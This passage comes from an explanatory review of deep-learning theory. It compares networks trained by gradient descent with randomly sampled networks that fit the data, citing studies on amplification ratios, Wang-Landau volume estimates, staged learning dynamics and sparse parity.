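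For example, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to output the product of four particular inputs out of 35, where each input is +1 or −1. They used gradient descent with weight decay and added random noise, which samples from the Bayesian posterior if it runs long enough. The neurons had not specialized with 100 training examples, but with 1,000, nine of the 512 correlated strongly with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs had become much larger than the rest.

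The Gaussian process cannot specialize in this way because its kernel treats all 52,360 ways of choosing four inputs out of 35 alike. With 1,000 examples, its average prediction is a combination of 1,000 fixed functions, which can on average explain at most 1,000/52,360, or about 2%, of the variation in such a target. If we used the Gaussian process to estimate P_B, we would credit gradient training with a huge amplification, even though the finite network's own posterior also favours the right features. This conclusion assumes that the noisy runs, which also followed gradients, lasted long enough to reach the posterior.

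Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) scaled down the network's output so that its features have to change for it to fit the data. They derived one formula for the predictions of Bayesian sampling and another for those of gradient descent with weight decay. Both gave lower test loss than the fixed kernels. Having two formulas is a reason not to assume that training and sampling still agree once features change. Their posterior also differs from P_B because it depends on the size of the outputs, whereas Guess and Check uses only the signs, which stay the same when all outputs shrink by the same factor.

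### Do features change what a network generalizes to?

Mingard and Louis, who worked on the original test, later contributed to evidence that good features can greatly reduce the data a network needs. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) compared trained networks with their neural tangent kernels, which describe gradient descent when features stay fixed. One task used staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. Beyond about 1,000 examples, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'. On CIFAR-10, the network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples.

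The same experiments partly support the defenders, because large changes in features did not reliably come with better generalization. By several common measures, networks trained on shuffled labels changed their features about as much as those trained on correct ones. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) likewise found that features changed in networks whose predictions were still those of a Gaussian process with a rescaled prior. It also points out that on most computer-vision tasks a suitable Gaussian process eventually outperforms fully connected networks, the kind used in the main MNIST experiment. Tasks like MNIST are therefore a lenient test of whether sampling can replace training.

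Training and random sampling also provably differ in a mathematical model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studied matrix factorization, where a network without nonlinear neurons reconstructs an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. When the network is wide compared with its depth, most weight settings that fit the measurements generalize badly, while gradient descent generalizes well. Sampling fails because, as width grows, the product of random weight matrices approaches a Gaussian matrix with nearly independent entries, so fixing some entries gives almost no information about the others. The paper also proves that the volume hypothesis holds in this model when the network is deep compared with its width.

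## Finite networks: trained weights compared with random weights that fit the data

For a finite network, Guess and Check gives the sampling posterior directly, with no infinite-width formula, but it can require too many draws to be practical. A network that labelled n images by coin toss would get them all right with probability 2^-n, so fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about 4.3 billion. With ten possible labels, the probability is 10^-n, so fitting 30 images would take 10^30 draws. Random networks can need fewer draws than this when the images are easy to separate, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of images. Researchers have therefore mostly used Guess and Check with two classes and at most a few dozen images.

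### The claim that random sampling matches SGD

Chiang and colleagues were the first to claim that Guess and Check generalizes about as well as SGD. They used a version of LeNet, a small image classifier from 1998, with more than 10,000 parameters. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and gave the network between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A network of this size can label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so fitting the training data did not guarantee good performance on new images. The Guess and Check networks still did much better than linear models, and about as well as SGD networks with a similar training loss.

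Chiang and colleagues compared only networks whose training losses fell in the same range, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because a ReLU network without bias terms can lower its loss without changing its predicted labels. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs, which lowers the cross-entropy loss if the labels are already correct. In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would do "much much better" without grouping networks by loss, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses.

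The amplification ratio doesn't group networks by loss, since P_B covers every network that fits. Suppose low-loss networks make up 5% of the random networks that fit and 90% of the trained ones. Their amplification ratio as a group is 18, even if the two methods agree perfectly within each range of loss. If low-loss networks also generalize better, as Chiang and colleagues found, training amplifies good generalization.

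For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search tries random changes to the best network so far. Both found networks that generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. Like SGD, these searches follow a path through weight space, so they do not sample from P_B, and Chiang and colleagues did not count them as direct support for the volume hypothesis. The results are better evidence that a network can learn to generalize without gradients.

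### How the starting weights changed the result

Peleg and Hein (2024, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*) traced the similar test accuracy of SGD and Guess and Check to an unusual choice of starting weights. They used LeNet to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, with eight training images of each digit and 2,008 test images, and collected 2,000 networks from each method. With weights initially drawn between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on the test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. SGD's average rose to 96.3% when they switched it to Kaiming initialization, a standard method that makes the starting weights smaller in layers with more inputs.

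Starting weights between −1 and 1 are very large for this network and produce very large outputs. As soon as the network predicts all the training labels correctly, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so SGD practically stops. With smaller starting weights, some loss remains after the network has fitted the data, so SGD keeps changing the weights.

Smaller weights don't improve Guess and Check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number changes no labels. P_B is therefore the same whether the uniform weights start large or small, and the whole improvement from 83.6% to 96.3% comes from a change in P_OPT. Larger starting weights changed only the path of training in Peleg and Hein's networks, whereas in the tanh networks that Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied they also changed the prior. So the same function can have quite different amplification ratios under two training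 recipes that start from the same prior over functions.

The average error rates give a rough measure of the effect. Sampled networks got 17.2% of the test images wrong, and SGD networks with the standard initialization got 3.7% wrong. If we weight each function by its share of the sampler's errors, the average amplification ratio is 3.7/17.2, or about 0.2, so by this measure training made error-prone functions about a fifth as common.

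The averages are less informative about accurate functions. Training can produce a group of functions in at most 100% of runs, so a group that makes up a tenth of P_B can have a ratio of at most 10. Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalize as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the weight space that fits the data. But 2,000 sampled networks are too few to distinguish a share of one in 100,000 from one in 10^30, and the possible amplification differs greatly between the two.

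Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check found. These networks already labelled every training image correctly and averaged 82.5% accuracy on the test images. SGD improved almost all of them and raised the average to 95%. By the end they resembled networks that SGD trained from random weights, so starting with a perfect fit gave them no advantage.

Much of the amplification therefore happened after the networks had fitted the data. Cross-entropy loss stays above zero even when all the labels are right, and SGD can lower it by increasing the margin, the distance from each image to the nearest point where the network's label would change. Peleg and Hein link SGD's better test accuracy to these larger margins, but margins may not explain all of it. After only one epoch of training from a standard initialization, SGD's networks had about the same losses as the sampled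 ones, after adjustment for output scale. At equal loss, SGD's networks were still more accurate on the test images.

### Width, depth and the number of good solutions

Peleg and Hein then varied LeNet's width, from 269 weights to 43,746, and trained it on up to 32 MNIST images. Wider networks generalized better after SGD. Random networks that fit the data were about equally accurate at every width, and their share of all random networks stayed the same too. A fully connected network and a small residual network gave similar results. As width increased, P_OPT changed but the accuracy of networks drawn from P_B hardly did, so the gap between SGD and sampling grew.

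Chiang and colleagues reported that sampled networks improve with width, but they compared networks with equal rescaled losses. Peleg and Hein object that the rescaling depends on the total size of each layer's weights, which is only loosely related to margins and isn't comparable across widths. They instead divided each network's outputs by the steepest rate at which those outputs change with the input, estimated at the training and test images. At a fixed loss on this scale, sampled networks got worse as width increased, so the direction of the trend depends on how equal loss is defined. Average accuracy over all the networks that fit the data, which doesn't require matching losses, barely changed with width.

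When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and did much better on the test set than after training on a few dozen. Weights that generalize well therefore existed even for this network, but SGD did not find them from the smaller training sets.

Adding layers, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of sampled networks and made networks that fit the data rarer. SGD also did worse on the harder pairs of classes, but about the same on 0 and 7. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth mainly to the architecture, because it appeared without any training. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

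They also repeated the width and depth comparisons with 128 images of 0 and 7, and saw the same trends. Guess and Check was able to fit all 128 images. Labelling them correctly by coin toss would take 2^128 draws, about 3 × 10^38, whereas a computer that drew a billion networks per second for a year would get through only 3 × 10^16. Random networks must therefore fit these images at least 20 orders of magnitude more often than coin tosses would. The untrained network was already strongly biased towards functions that separate 0 from 7, and SGD still did better than that bias alone.

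### The Wang-Landau method

Guess and Check spends nearly all its time on networks that do not fit the data. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count a material's states at each energy, avoids much of this waste. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues point out in *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) that counting states one by one is infeasible even for a single neuron with 100 weights of −1 or +1.

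The quantity to estimate is the density of states g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. For continuous weights it is a volume instead of a number. Suppose we walk through weight space by changing a few weights at random and accepting every change. The walk visits each pair (A, Q) in proportion to g(A, Q), so it almost never reaches a training accuracy of 100%. If we already knew g, we could make the walk visit all pairs equally often by accepting a move from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′) with probability

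min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

A move to a pair that is a million times rarer always goes ahead, and the reverse move goes ahead one time in a million. Since g is unknown, the algorithm builds up an estimate of it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept or reject the change with the probability above, using the current estimate of g.
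4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current pair by f, and add one to the number of visits to that pair.
5. When every pair has had nearly as many visits as the average, set the visit counts back to zero, replace f with its square root, and continue walking.
6. Stop when f is so close to 1 that further visits hardly change the estimate.

If the estimate for some pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and each visit raises the estimate. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true values. Early rounds with a large f find the rough shape of g, and later rounds refine it.

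To predict the test accuracy of a network that Guess and Check would return, we find the accuracy at which g is largest among networks with no training errors. If g falls steeply on both sides of this peak, nearly every random network that fits the training data has about that accuracy. The walk uses the test labels, so we can use it to measure weight space but not to train a network.

### Tasks where typical networks beat trained ones

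Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the method on a task with two intertwined spirals. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, and learned from 40 points to tell which spiral a new point belongs to. Zhang limited each weight to a fixed range to make the total volume finite, and trained 100 networks with Adam under each set of conditions. The trained networks' average accuracy on new points was between 71% and 78%. Random weights with the same training loss averaged between 83% and 87%, and were 9 to 12 points more accurate than the trained networks under every set of conditions.

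Training the largest networks for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 lowered their loss and raised their accuracy from 74% to 78%, but random weights with the same lower loss averaged 87%.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to four tasks. Their version of the algorithm borrows from molecular simulations, treating the weights as particle positions and the loss as energy, so the walk can use the gradient of the loss to move efficiently. They used 40 points and a network with 116 parameters for the spiral task, and 250 images and a network with 362 parameters for MNIST. The typical low-loss MNIST network classified about 76% of new images correctly, compared with about 68% for networks trained with SGD.

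Across the four tasks, typical low-loss networks generally matched or beat networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of volume. The advantage shrank as width increased, and in one task it had disappeared at a width of 1,000.

These results support one version of the volume hypothesis, that networks that generalize well fill most of the low-loss weight space. They count against Fan and colleagues' version, in which gradient descent and random sampling reach a given test loss with similar probability, so the amplification ratio should be near 1. In the spiral and small MNIST experiments, gradient training favoured networks that generalize worse than the typical low-loss network. The ratio was below 1 for networks that generalize well and above 1 for some that generalize badly.

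Peleg and Hein found amplification in the opposite direction. In both sets of experiments, training moved away from the typical solution, but not always towards better generalization.

### Ten classes and up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. Peleg and Hein's main experiments used at most 32 training examples, and Pakman and colleagues considered Yang and colleagues' training sets large. They used Wang-Landau to study training sets of intermediate size, with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST.

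To make the volume easier to estimate, they restricted every weight to −1 or +1. Their base model had one convolutional layer with six filters and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, for a total of 75,958 weights. They also tested a deeper model with a second convolutional layer and a wider one with 128 hidden neurons and 151,862 weights. They ran several walks in parallel, each confined to a narrow range of test accuracy, and exchanged networks between walks whose ranges overlapped. The longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

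For training, they used BinaryConnect, an algorithm that keeps a continuous copy of each weight. The network computes its outputs with the signs of these copies, and the gradient steps change the copies themselves. In the base model, this gave the following test accuracies with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step:

| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Sampling errors per gradient-descent error |
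|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Between 30 and 300 examples, the gap in accuracy narrowed a great deal for all three models, on both data sets, with both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. Between 300 and 600 examples, it narrowed in eight of these twelve comparisons and widened in the other four. With 600 examples, gradient training was still more accurate in all twelve, by 5.4 to 13.5 points.

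Whether the advantage of training shrank also depends on how we measure it. For the base model on MNIST, the ratio of the sampled networks' errors to the trained networks' errors rose from 1.7 with 30 examples to 2.2 with 600, so by that measure the advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank by either measure.

The optimizer also mattered. With 600 MNIST examples, replacing full-batch gradient descent with SGD lowered the base model's accuracy from 88.5% to 81.7%, which halved the gap even though the sampling posterior did not change.

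### A smaller gap in accuracy can hide a larger amplification

With enough data, the gap in accuracy between trained and randomly sampled networks should close, even if the two methods still favour very different functions. Buzaglo and colleagues, and Madhow and Wang, proved error bounds for random networks that fit the data. When a smaller network explains the data, these bounds fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Sampled networks then approach perfect accuracy, so trained networks cannot be much more accurate.

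The amplification ratio depends on how rare the trained networks' accuracy is among the random networks that fit. Pakman and colleagues found that g falls rapidly on either side of its peak. In the base MNIST model with 600 examples, the peak is at 75.0%, while networks trained by gradient descent averaged 88.5% with a spread of half a point. Guess and Check would almost never return a network that accurate, but gradient descent did nearly every time, so the amplification ratio for well-generalizing networks was very large.

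More data also made the peak sharper in all three models and on both data sets. Near its peak, the logarithm of g is roughly a parabola. A network whose test accuracy is d points above the peak is then rarer than the typical network by a factor of about

e^(cd²/2)

where c is the curvature of the parabola. Between 30 and 600 examples, the base model's gap on MNIST fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, which divides d² by five. If the curvature rose more than fivefold over the same range, the trained networks' accuracy became rarer among networks that fit, and training had to amplify it more, even though the gap in accuracy halved.

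This calculation extrapolates the parabola well beyond the measured range. Pakman and colleagues estimated g only over a range of test accuracy about ten points wide, and most of the trained networks in these experiments fall outside that range. Their curves show that the ratio is large in these cases, but not how large.

### Does the amount of data reconcile the studies?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the volume of good solutions matters more as data accumulate. The trend in their own experiments fits this account, but the number of examples alone cannot explain all the differences between studies. Random sampling did well on Yang and colleagues' spiral task, which had only 40 training examples, barely more than Peleg and Hein's largest ordinary training set. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues found sampling about 8 percentage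 points ahead with 250 images, whereas Pakman and colleagues found gradient descent 16.6 percentage points ahead with 300.

The networks differed much more than the amounts of data. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 1.4 parameters per training image. Pakman and colleagues' base model had 127 weights per image even with 600 images, and Peleg and Hein's full LeNet had more than 2,700 with 16 images. A small network may have to use most of its parameters just to fit the data, which leaves fewer solutions that fit but generalize badly. It may also be harder to train well.

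Width is therefore a plausible alternative explanation. SGD did better relative to sampling as width increased in two sets of experiments. Its lead grew in Peleg and Hein's, while the gap by which it trailed shrank in Yang and colleagues'. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* also proves, for matrix factorization, that sampling fails in wide networks. Pakman and colleagues' results fit this trend less well. In five of their six comparisons, sampled networks were slightly more accurate in the wider model, by up to 2.4 points, and gradient training's lead grew with width in only eight of twelve cases.

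The studies also differ in what counts as fitting the data. Peleg and Hein required only that a network make no training errors, as did Pakman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues compared networks with low training loss. When the size of the weights is limited, a network can reach low loss only by classifying the training examples with a comfortable margin, which excludes many of the poor solutions that Guess and Check accepts. This stricter requirement may explain why sampling did better in Yang and colleagues' study. Zhang's results are some evidence against this explanation, because typical networks were also accurate on the spiral task when the only requirement was to make no training errors.

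Binary weights may also have put sampling at a disadvantage. Each weight is −1 or +1, so random sampling cannot switch off a neuron by setting its outgoing weight to zero. Switching off neurons this way is one reason simple functions gain probability in networks with ordinary weights. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks differ from typical ones with continuous weights and that they did not set out to model large-scale training.

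The close match that Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST fits several of these explanations. Their training set was far larger than any used in the studies that sampled finite networks, and their sampler had to match the labels closely, not just their signs. They also usually stopped training at zero errors, before the later stage in which SGD improved Peleg and Hein's randomly found networks.

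## How gradient descent amplifies a weak initial signal

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, gradient training regularly reached networks that random sampling almost never returned. Compound growth is one way this can happen. When a circuit multiplies trainable weights together, the gradient on each weight depends on the size of the others, so the circuit grows faster as its weights get larger. A circuit with a modestly higher growth rate can then overtake one that started much larger.

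### Two paths competing for one target

The following toy network is only an illustration. It has several parallel paths from a single input x to the output:

f(x) = Σ c_i a_i b_i x

Path i has two trainable weights, a_i and b_i, and a fixed gain c_i, which sets how strongly the path affects the output. The target is f(x) = x, so the contributions v_i = c_i a_i b_i should add up to 1. Let e = 1 − Σ v_i be the remaining error, and let the loss be e²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

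da_i/dt = c_i b_i e and db_i/dt = c_i a_i e

If the weights are balanced at the start (a_i = b_i), they stay balanced, and the two rates combine into

d(ln v_i)/dt = 2 c_i e

Every path has the same e, so only the gains can change the ratio between two paths. In the time it takes a path with gain 1 to grow by a factor of G, a path with gain 2 grows by G² and a path with gain 3 by G³. Training ends when the contributions add up to 1.

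Suppose the strong path starts at 10^-3 with gain 1, and the weak path starts at 10^-6 with gain 2. By the time the strong path has grown 618-fold, to 0.62, the weak path has grown 618²-fold, to 0.38.

| Starting contributions (weak, strong) | Gain of the weak path | Weak path's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6, 10^-3 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10^-6, 10^-3 | 2 | 38% |
| 10^-6, 10^-3 | 3 | 90% |
| 10^-12, 10^-9 | 2 | 99.9% |

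Equal gains preserve the initial ratio of one to a thousand. The weak path needs about 2.1 times the gain of the strong one to finish ahead. In the last row, both paths start a million times smaller and so have longer to grow, and the weak path now finishes well ahead with the same twofold gain. With smaller starting weights, the outcome depends more on growth rates and less on the initial ratio.

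Both paths compute the same function here, so only the circuit that computes it changes. The function would also change if the paths used different features that agree on the training data, such as an animal's shape and the photo's background.

When a weak path overtakes a stronger one, the amplification ratio may or may not exceed 1, depending on why the weak path started behind. Suppose the initialization distribution gives it systematically smaller weights, so that its typical contribution is 10^-6. If the weights are normally distributed, a random network that fits the target has a probability of only about 10^-390,000 of giving this path 90% of the output. Gradient training with a gain of 3 gives the path that share from a typical start, so the amplification ratio is enormous.

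If instead both paths have the same distribution and one started weak by chance, random sampling also favours the path with the higher gain, because it can reach the target with smaller and therefore more likely weights. With a spread of weights that makes 10^-3 typical for the path with gain 1, the path with gain 3 would carry more than 99% of the output in most random networks that fit. Gradient training gives it 90% after its weak start, so sampling favours it more than training does in this case.

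### Learning in stages

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this growth law for deep linear networks, whose neurons output plain weighted sums. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. If u is how much of a pattern the network has learned, then for uncorrelated inputs and balanced weights

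τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ depends on the learning rate. The strength of the pattern now sets the growth rate, and the time to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s.

The resulting curve stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. With s = 1 and u starting at 10^-6, the network takes 5.8 units of time to learn a tenth of the pattern and only 2.2 more to reach nine tenths. Halfway through the time it takes to learn half the pattern, u has grown a thousandfold, but the loss has fallen by 0.2%. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely matched simulated linear networks with small random weights, and that a network with tanh neurons behaved similarly on the same task.

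In a wide enough linear network, growth rates affect only the order in which the network learns patterns, because it eventually learns them all. They can change the final result if training stops early, or if the hidden layer is too narrow for all the patterns, so that the network learns only the strongest. They can also change it if one circuit removes the error that another needs to grow, as in the two-path example.

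A pattern can also grow faster because several tasks use it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) describes learning in linear networks with switchable connections as a race between pathways, in which pathways that are reused more learn faster. This biases training towards shared representations.

In many networks with small starting weights, learning alternates between plateaus and sudden drops in loss. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) showed that at these saddles a wide network can compute the same function as a narrower one. With each drop, the network gains one or a few effective units, such as neurons or attention heads, so it first learns functions that need few units.

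Zhang and colleagues found two ways in which one unit or direction can pull ahead. In two-layer linear networks, the direction that matches the strongest pattern in the data grows fastest. Suppose the starting weights are around 10^-6 and the second pattern is half as strong as the first. When the weights for the first pattern reach about 1, those for the second are still only about 10^-3. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the layers in language models, the unit with the largest initial weights pulls ahead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the second is still at about 0.002 when the first reaches 1, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 500.

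Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, gave a general rule for two-layer networks with small initial weights. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are near zero. Its utility is the correlation between its output and the remaining error, measured with its weights scaled to length 1. A dormant neuron first turns towards a useful direction and then grows, and it becomes active when its accumulated utility passes a threshold. For a neuron with initial weights of length r, the threshold is proportional to

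ln(1/r) if κ = 2

(r^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) if κ > 2

Here κ is the lowest power of the weights that appears in the utility, which is 2 if the neuron's effect comes from a product of two small weights and 3 if it comes from a product of three. If one neuron starts at 10^-3 and another at 10^-6, the smaller one needs twice as much accumulated utility when κ = 2 and a thousand times as much when κ = 3. An initial disadvantage is therefore easy to overcome in circuits that multiply two small weights and much harder in circuits that multiply three or more.

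Which unit starts largest may not affect the learned function, since any of several identical attention heads could take the same role. With more heads, the gaps between their starting sizes are smaller, so each head grows sooner after the previous one. Zhang and colleagues found that more heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, whereas more neurons made little difference in linear networks.

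Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, described two phases of training in very large linear networks. The directions in the network first turn towards the patterns in the data, then grow. The analysis assumes uncorrelated inputs, output weights of zero, and random input weights whose size depends on a small number ρ. During the first phase, the loss stays at its starting value, and the length of this phase does not depend on ρ. Growth takes longer. By time ln(1/ρ)/(2s), the network has learned the patterns stronger than s, provided it has enough neurons. With ρ = 10^-8, it learns a pattern of strength 1 at around time 9 and one of strength 0.5 at around time 18.

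Other models have the same logarithmic delay. In *Focus and Dilution* (2026), an attention model with initial weights of size ε stays near its first saddle for a time of order ln(1/ε). *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derives a separate switch-on time for each coordinate, also proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting size. Because a logarithm grows slowly, even very weak signals can become large within a practical training run.

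All this depends on small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus, and they expect networks with large random initial weights not to learn in such stages at all. Tanh networks with small initial weights begin learning as linear networks do, but they probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

### Finding one direction among thousands

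In a realistic network, a feature often corresponds to a direction in a high-dimensional space. If the network's weights form a random vector of length 1 in N dimensions, its overlap m with a given target direction is typically about 1/√N, or 0.01 for N = 10,000, and a strong overlap is extremely unlikely. Whether training can enlarge the overlap depends on how the loss changes near m = 0.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied problems with one hidden direction where the average loss over all possible data depends only on m. Near zero it has the form

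loss ≈ constant − C m^k

The information exponent k is the lowest power of the overlap m with a non-zero coefficient. The gradient increases m with a strength proportional to m^(k−1). For k = 1, this strength does not depend on m. For k = 2, it is proportional to m, so the overlap compounds. For k = 3 and m = 0.01, the factor m^(k−1) is one ten-thousandth of its value at full overlap.

When k is 3 or more, following the average gradient from m = 1/√N takes time proportional to N^((k−2)/2). SGD uses one example at a time, and the noise in each update can overwhelm a weak signal unless the steps are small. Taking smaller steps squares this factor, so the number of examples needed grows as N × N^(k−2) = N^(k−1).

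| Information exponent k | Examples needed, ignoring constants and extra logarithms | For N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 10^4 |
| 2 | N ln N | 10^5 |
| 3 | N² | 10^8 |
| 4 | N³ | 10^12 |

With enough examples, the overlap approaches 1 with a probability that tends to 1 as N grows. Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the initial overlap has the right sign, which happens in half of all random starts, though in some problems either sign works. Training then nearly always produces an alignment that is exponentially rare among random vectors. It uses nearly all the data to reach a noticeable overlap. The final descent needs only about N examples, roughly one in 10,000 of the total for k = 3 and N = 10,000.

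Targets that look alike can have very different information exponents. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, and let z be the input's component along the hidden direction. The target z³ has an exponent of 1 because it is correlated with z. Subtracting 3z removes that correlation, and z³ − 3z has an exponent of 3. In 10,000 dimensions, this raises the number of examples needed from on the order of 10^4 to 10^8.

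Ben Arous and colleagues used a version of SGD that rescales the weights to length 1 after every step. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proved a matching lower bound of roughly N^(k−1) steps for standard SGD when k is at least 2. But these bounds assume that each example appears once and that the loss is suitable, such as squared error. Using each example twice can effectively transform the labels, as *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) explains, and some transformations lower the exponent. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) notes that a different loss function can also do this.

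The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 1 or 2 for every polynomial target, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). A solution that one training recipe cannot reach may therefore be easy for another to find, even when both start from the same random weights.

A target can also supply intermediate steps. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines a target's leap, which measures how many new variables the network must learn at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can learn one variable at a time. The paper conjectures that training time in d dimensions grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1. By this rule, the product takes about d³ steps and the sum about d².

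### Hidden progress on sparse parity

In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k particular bits. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. This is a harder test because a guess with only two of the three bits right is uncorrelated with the label.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the probability of a random network correlating substantially with a sparse parity falls exponentially with the number of input bits. They trained 15 kinds of network, including ordinary ReLU networks and single neurons with unusual activation functions, to compute parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using many batch sizes, loss functions and initializations. Despite the weak initial signal, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least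 a fifth of the runs, for at least one of four learning rates.

The loss typically stayed flat for most of the run and then suddenly fell. Barak and colleagues found several signs that training was not a random search, even though the loss curve resembles one. None of a million runs finished near the start, whereas random search would finish most often on its earliest tries. The initial weights affected the finishing time much more than the random choice of examples did. Beyond a certain width, adding neurons stopped shortening training, although random search would keep getting faster with more parallel attempts.

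The gradient contains a signal that is not visible in the loss. For one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient on weight i is, up to sign, the correlation between the label times x_i and an indicator that is 1 when the inputs add up to at least zero. If bit i is one of the k relevant bits, multiplying the label by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. The indicator is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients.

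For n = 51 bits and k = 2, the gradient is about 0.056 on each relevant weight and 0.0011 on each irrelevant one, making the relevant gradient 49 times larger. For k = 4, the relevant gradient falls to 0.0011 but is still 16 times the irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two gradients the Fourier gap. It shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it above the noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

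During the plateau, the relevant weights gradually moved away from their starting values while accuracy stayed near chance. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, Barak and colleagues proved that the error rate is at least 49% for nearly all of the time before success, when k is at least 3 and the number of bits, n, is large. Their theorem for ReLU networks is narrower than their experiments, since it requires initial weights of +1 or −1 and batches of about n^k examples. In the experiments, the time to success grew faster than the predicted power law for large n.

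In these results, training turns a very rare alignment into the usual outcome, but this doesn't establish a large amplification ratio. A bound proved by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that, with as many examples as SGD used, nearly every random network that fits them would also agree closely with the parity. Gradient descent finds the solution in a feasible number of steps, whereas Guess and Check would need an exponential number of draws. To find a difference in what the two methods produce, we need a problem whose data allow several answers.

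### Width and depth in matrix factorization

Matrix factorization is such a problem because there are fewer measurements than entries in the unknown matrix. The matrix has low rank, meaning that each row is a weighted sum of the same few row patterns. The network estimates the matrix as a product of d weight matrices, and the generalization loss is the error on unmeasured quantities.

The first theorem in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* concerns width. It allows a linear network or one with an antisymmetric activation such as tanh, where reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign. The initial weights must be independent and symmetric around zero, with the standard scaling for width. Let T be the event that the training loss is below a fixed cutoff, and let A be the event that the generalization loss is below another fixed cutoff. As the width k grows,

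P(A | T) − P(A) → 0

For normally distributed weights, this difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. As k grows, Guess and Check therefore ends up generalizing no better than a single random network chosen without looking at the data, even though it keeps only networks that fit the training data.

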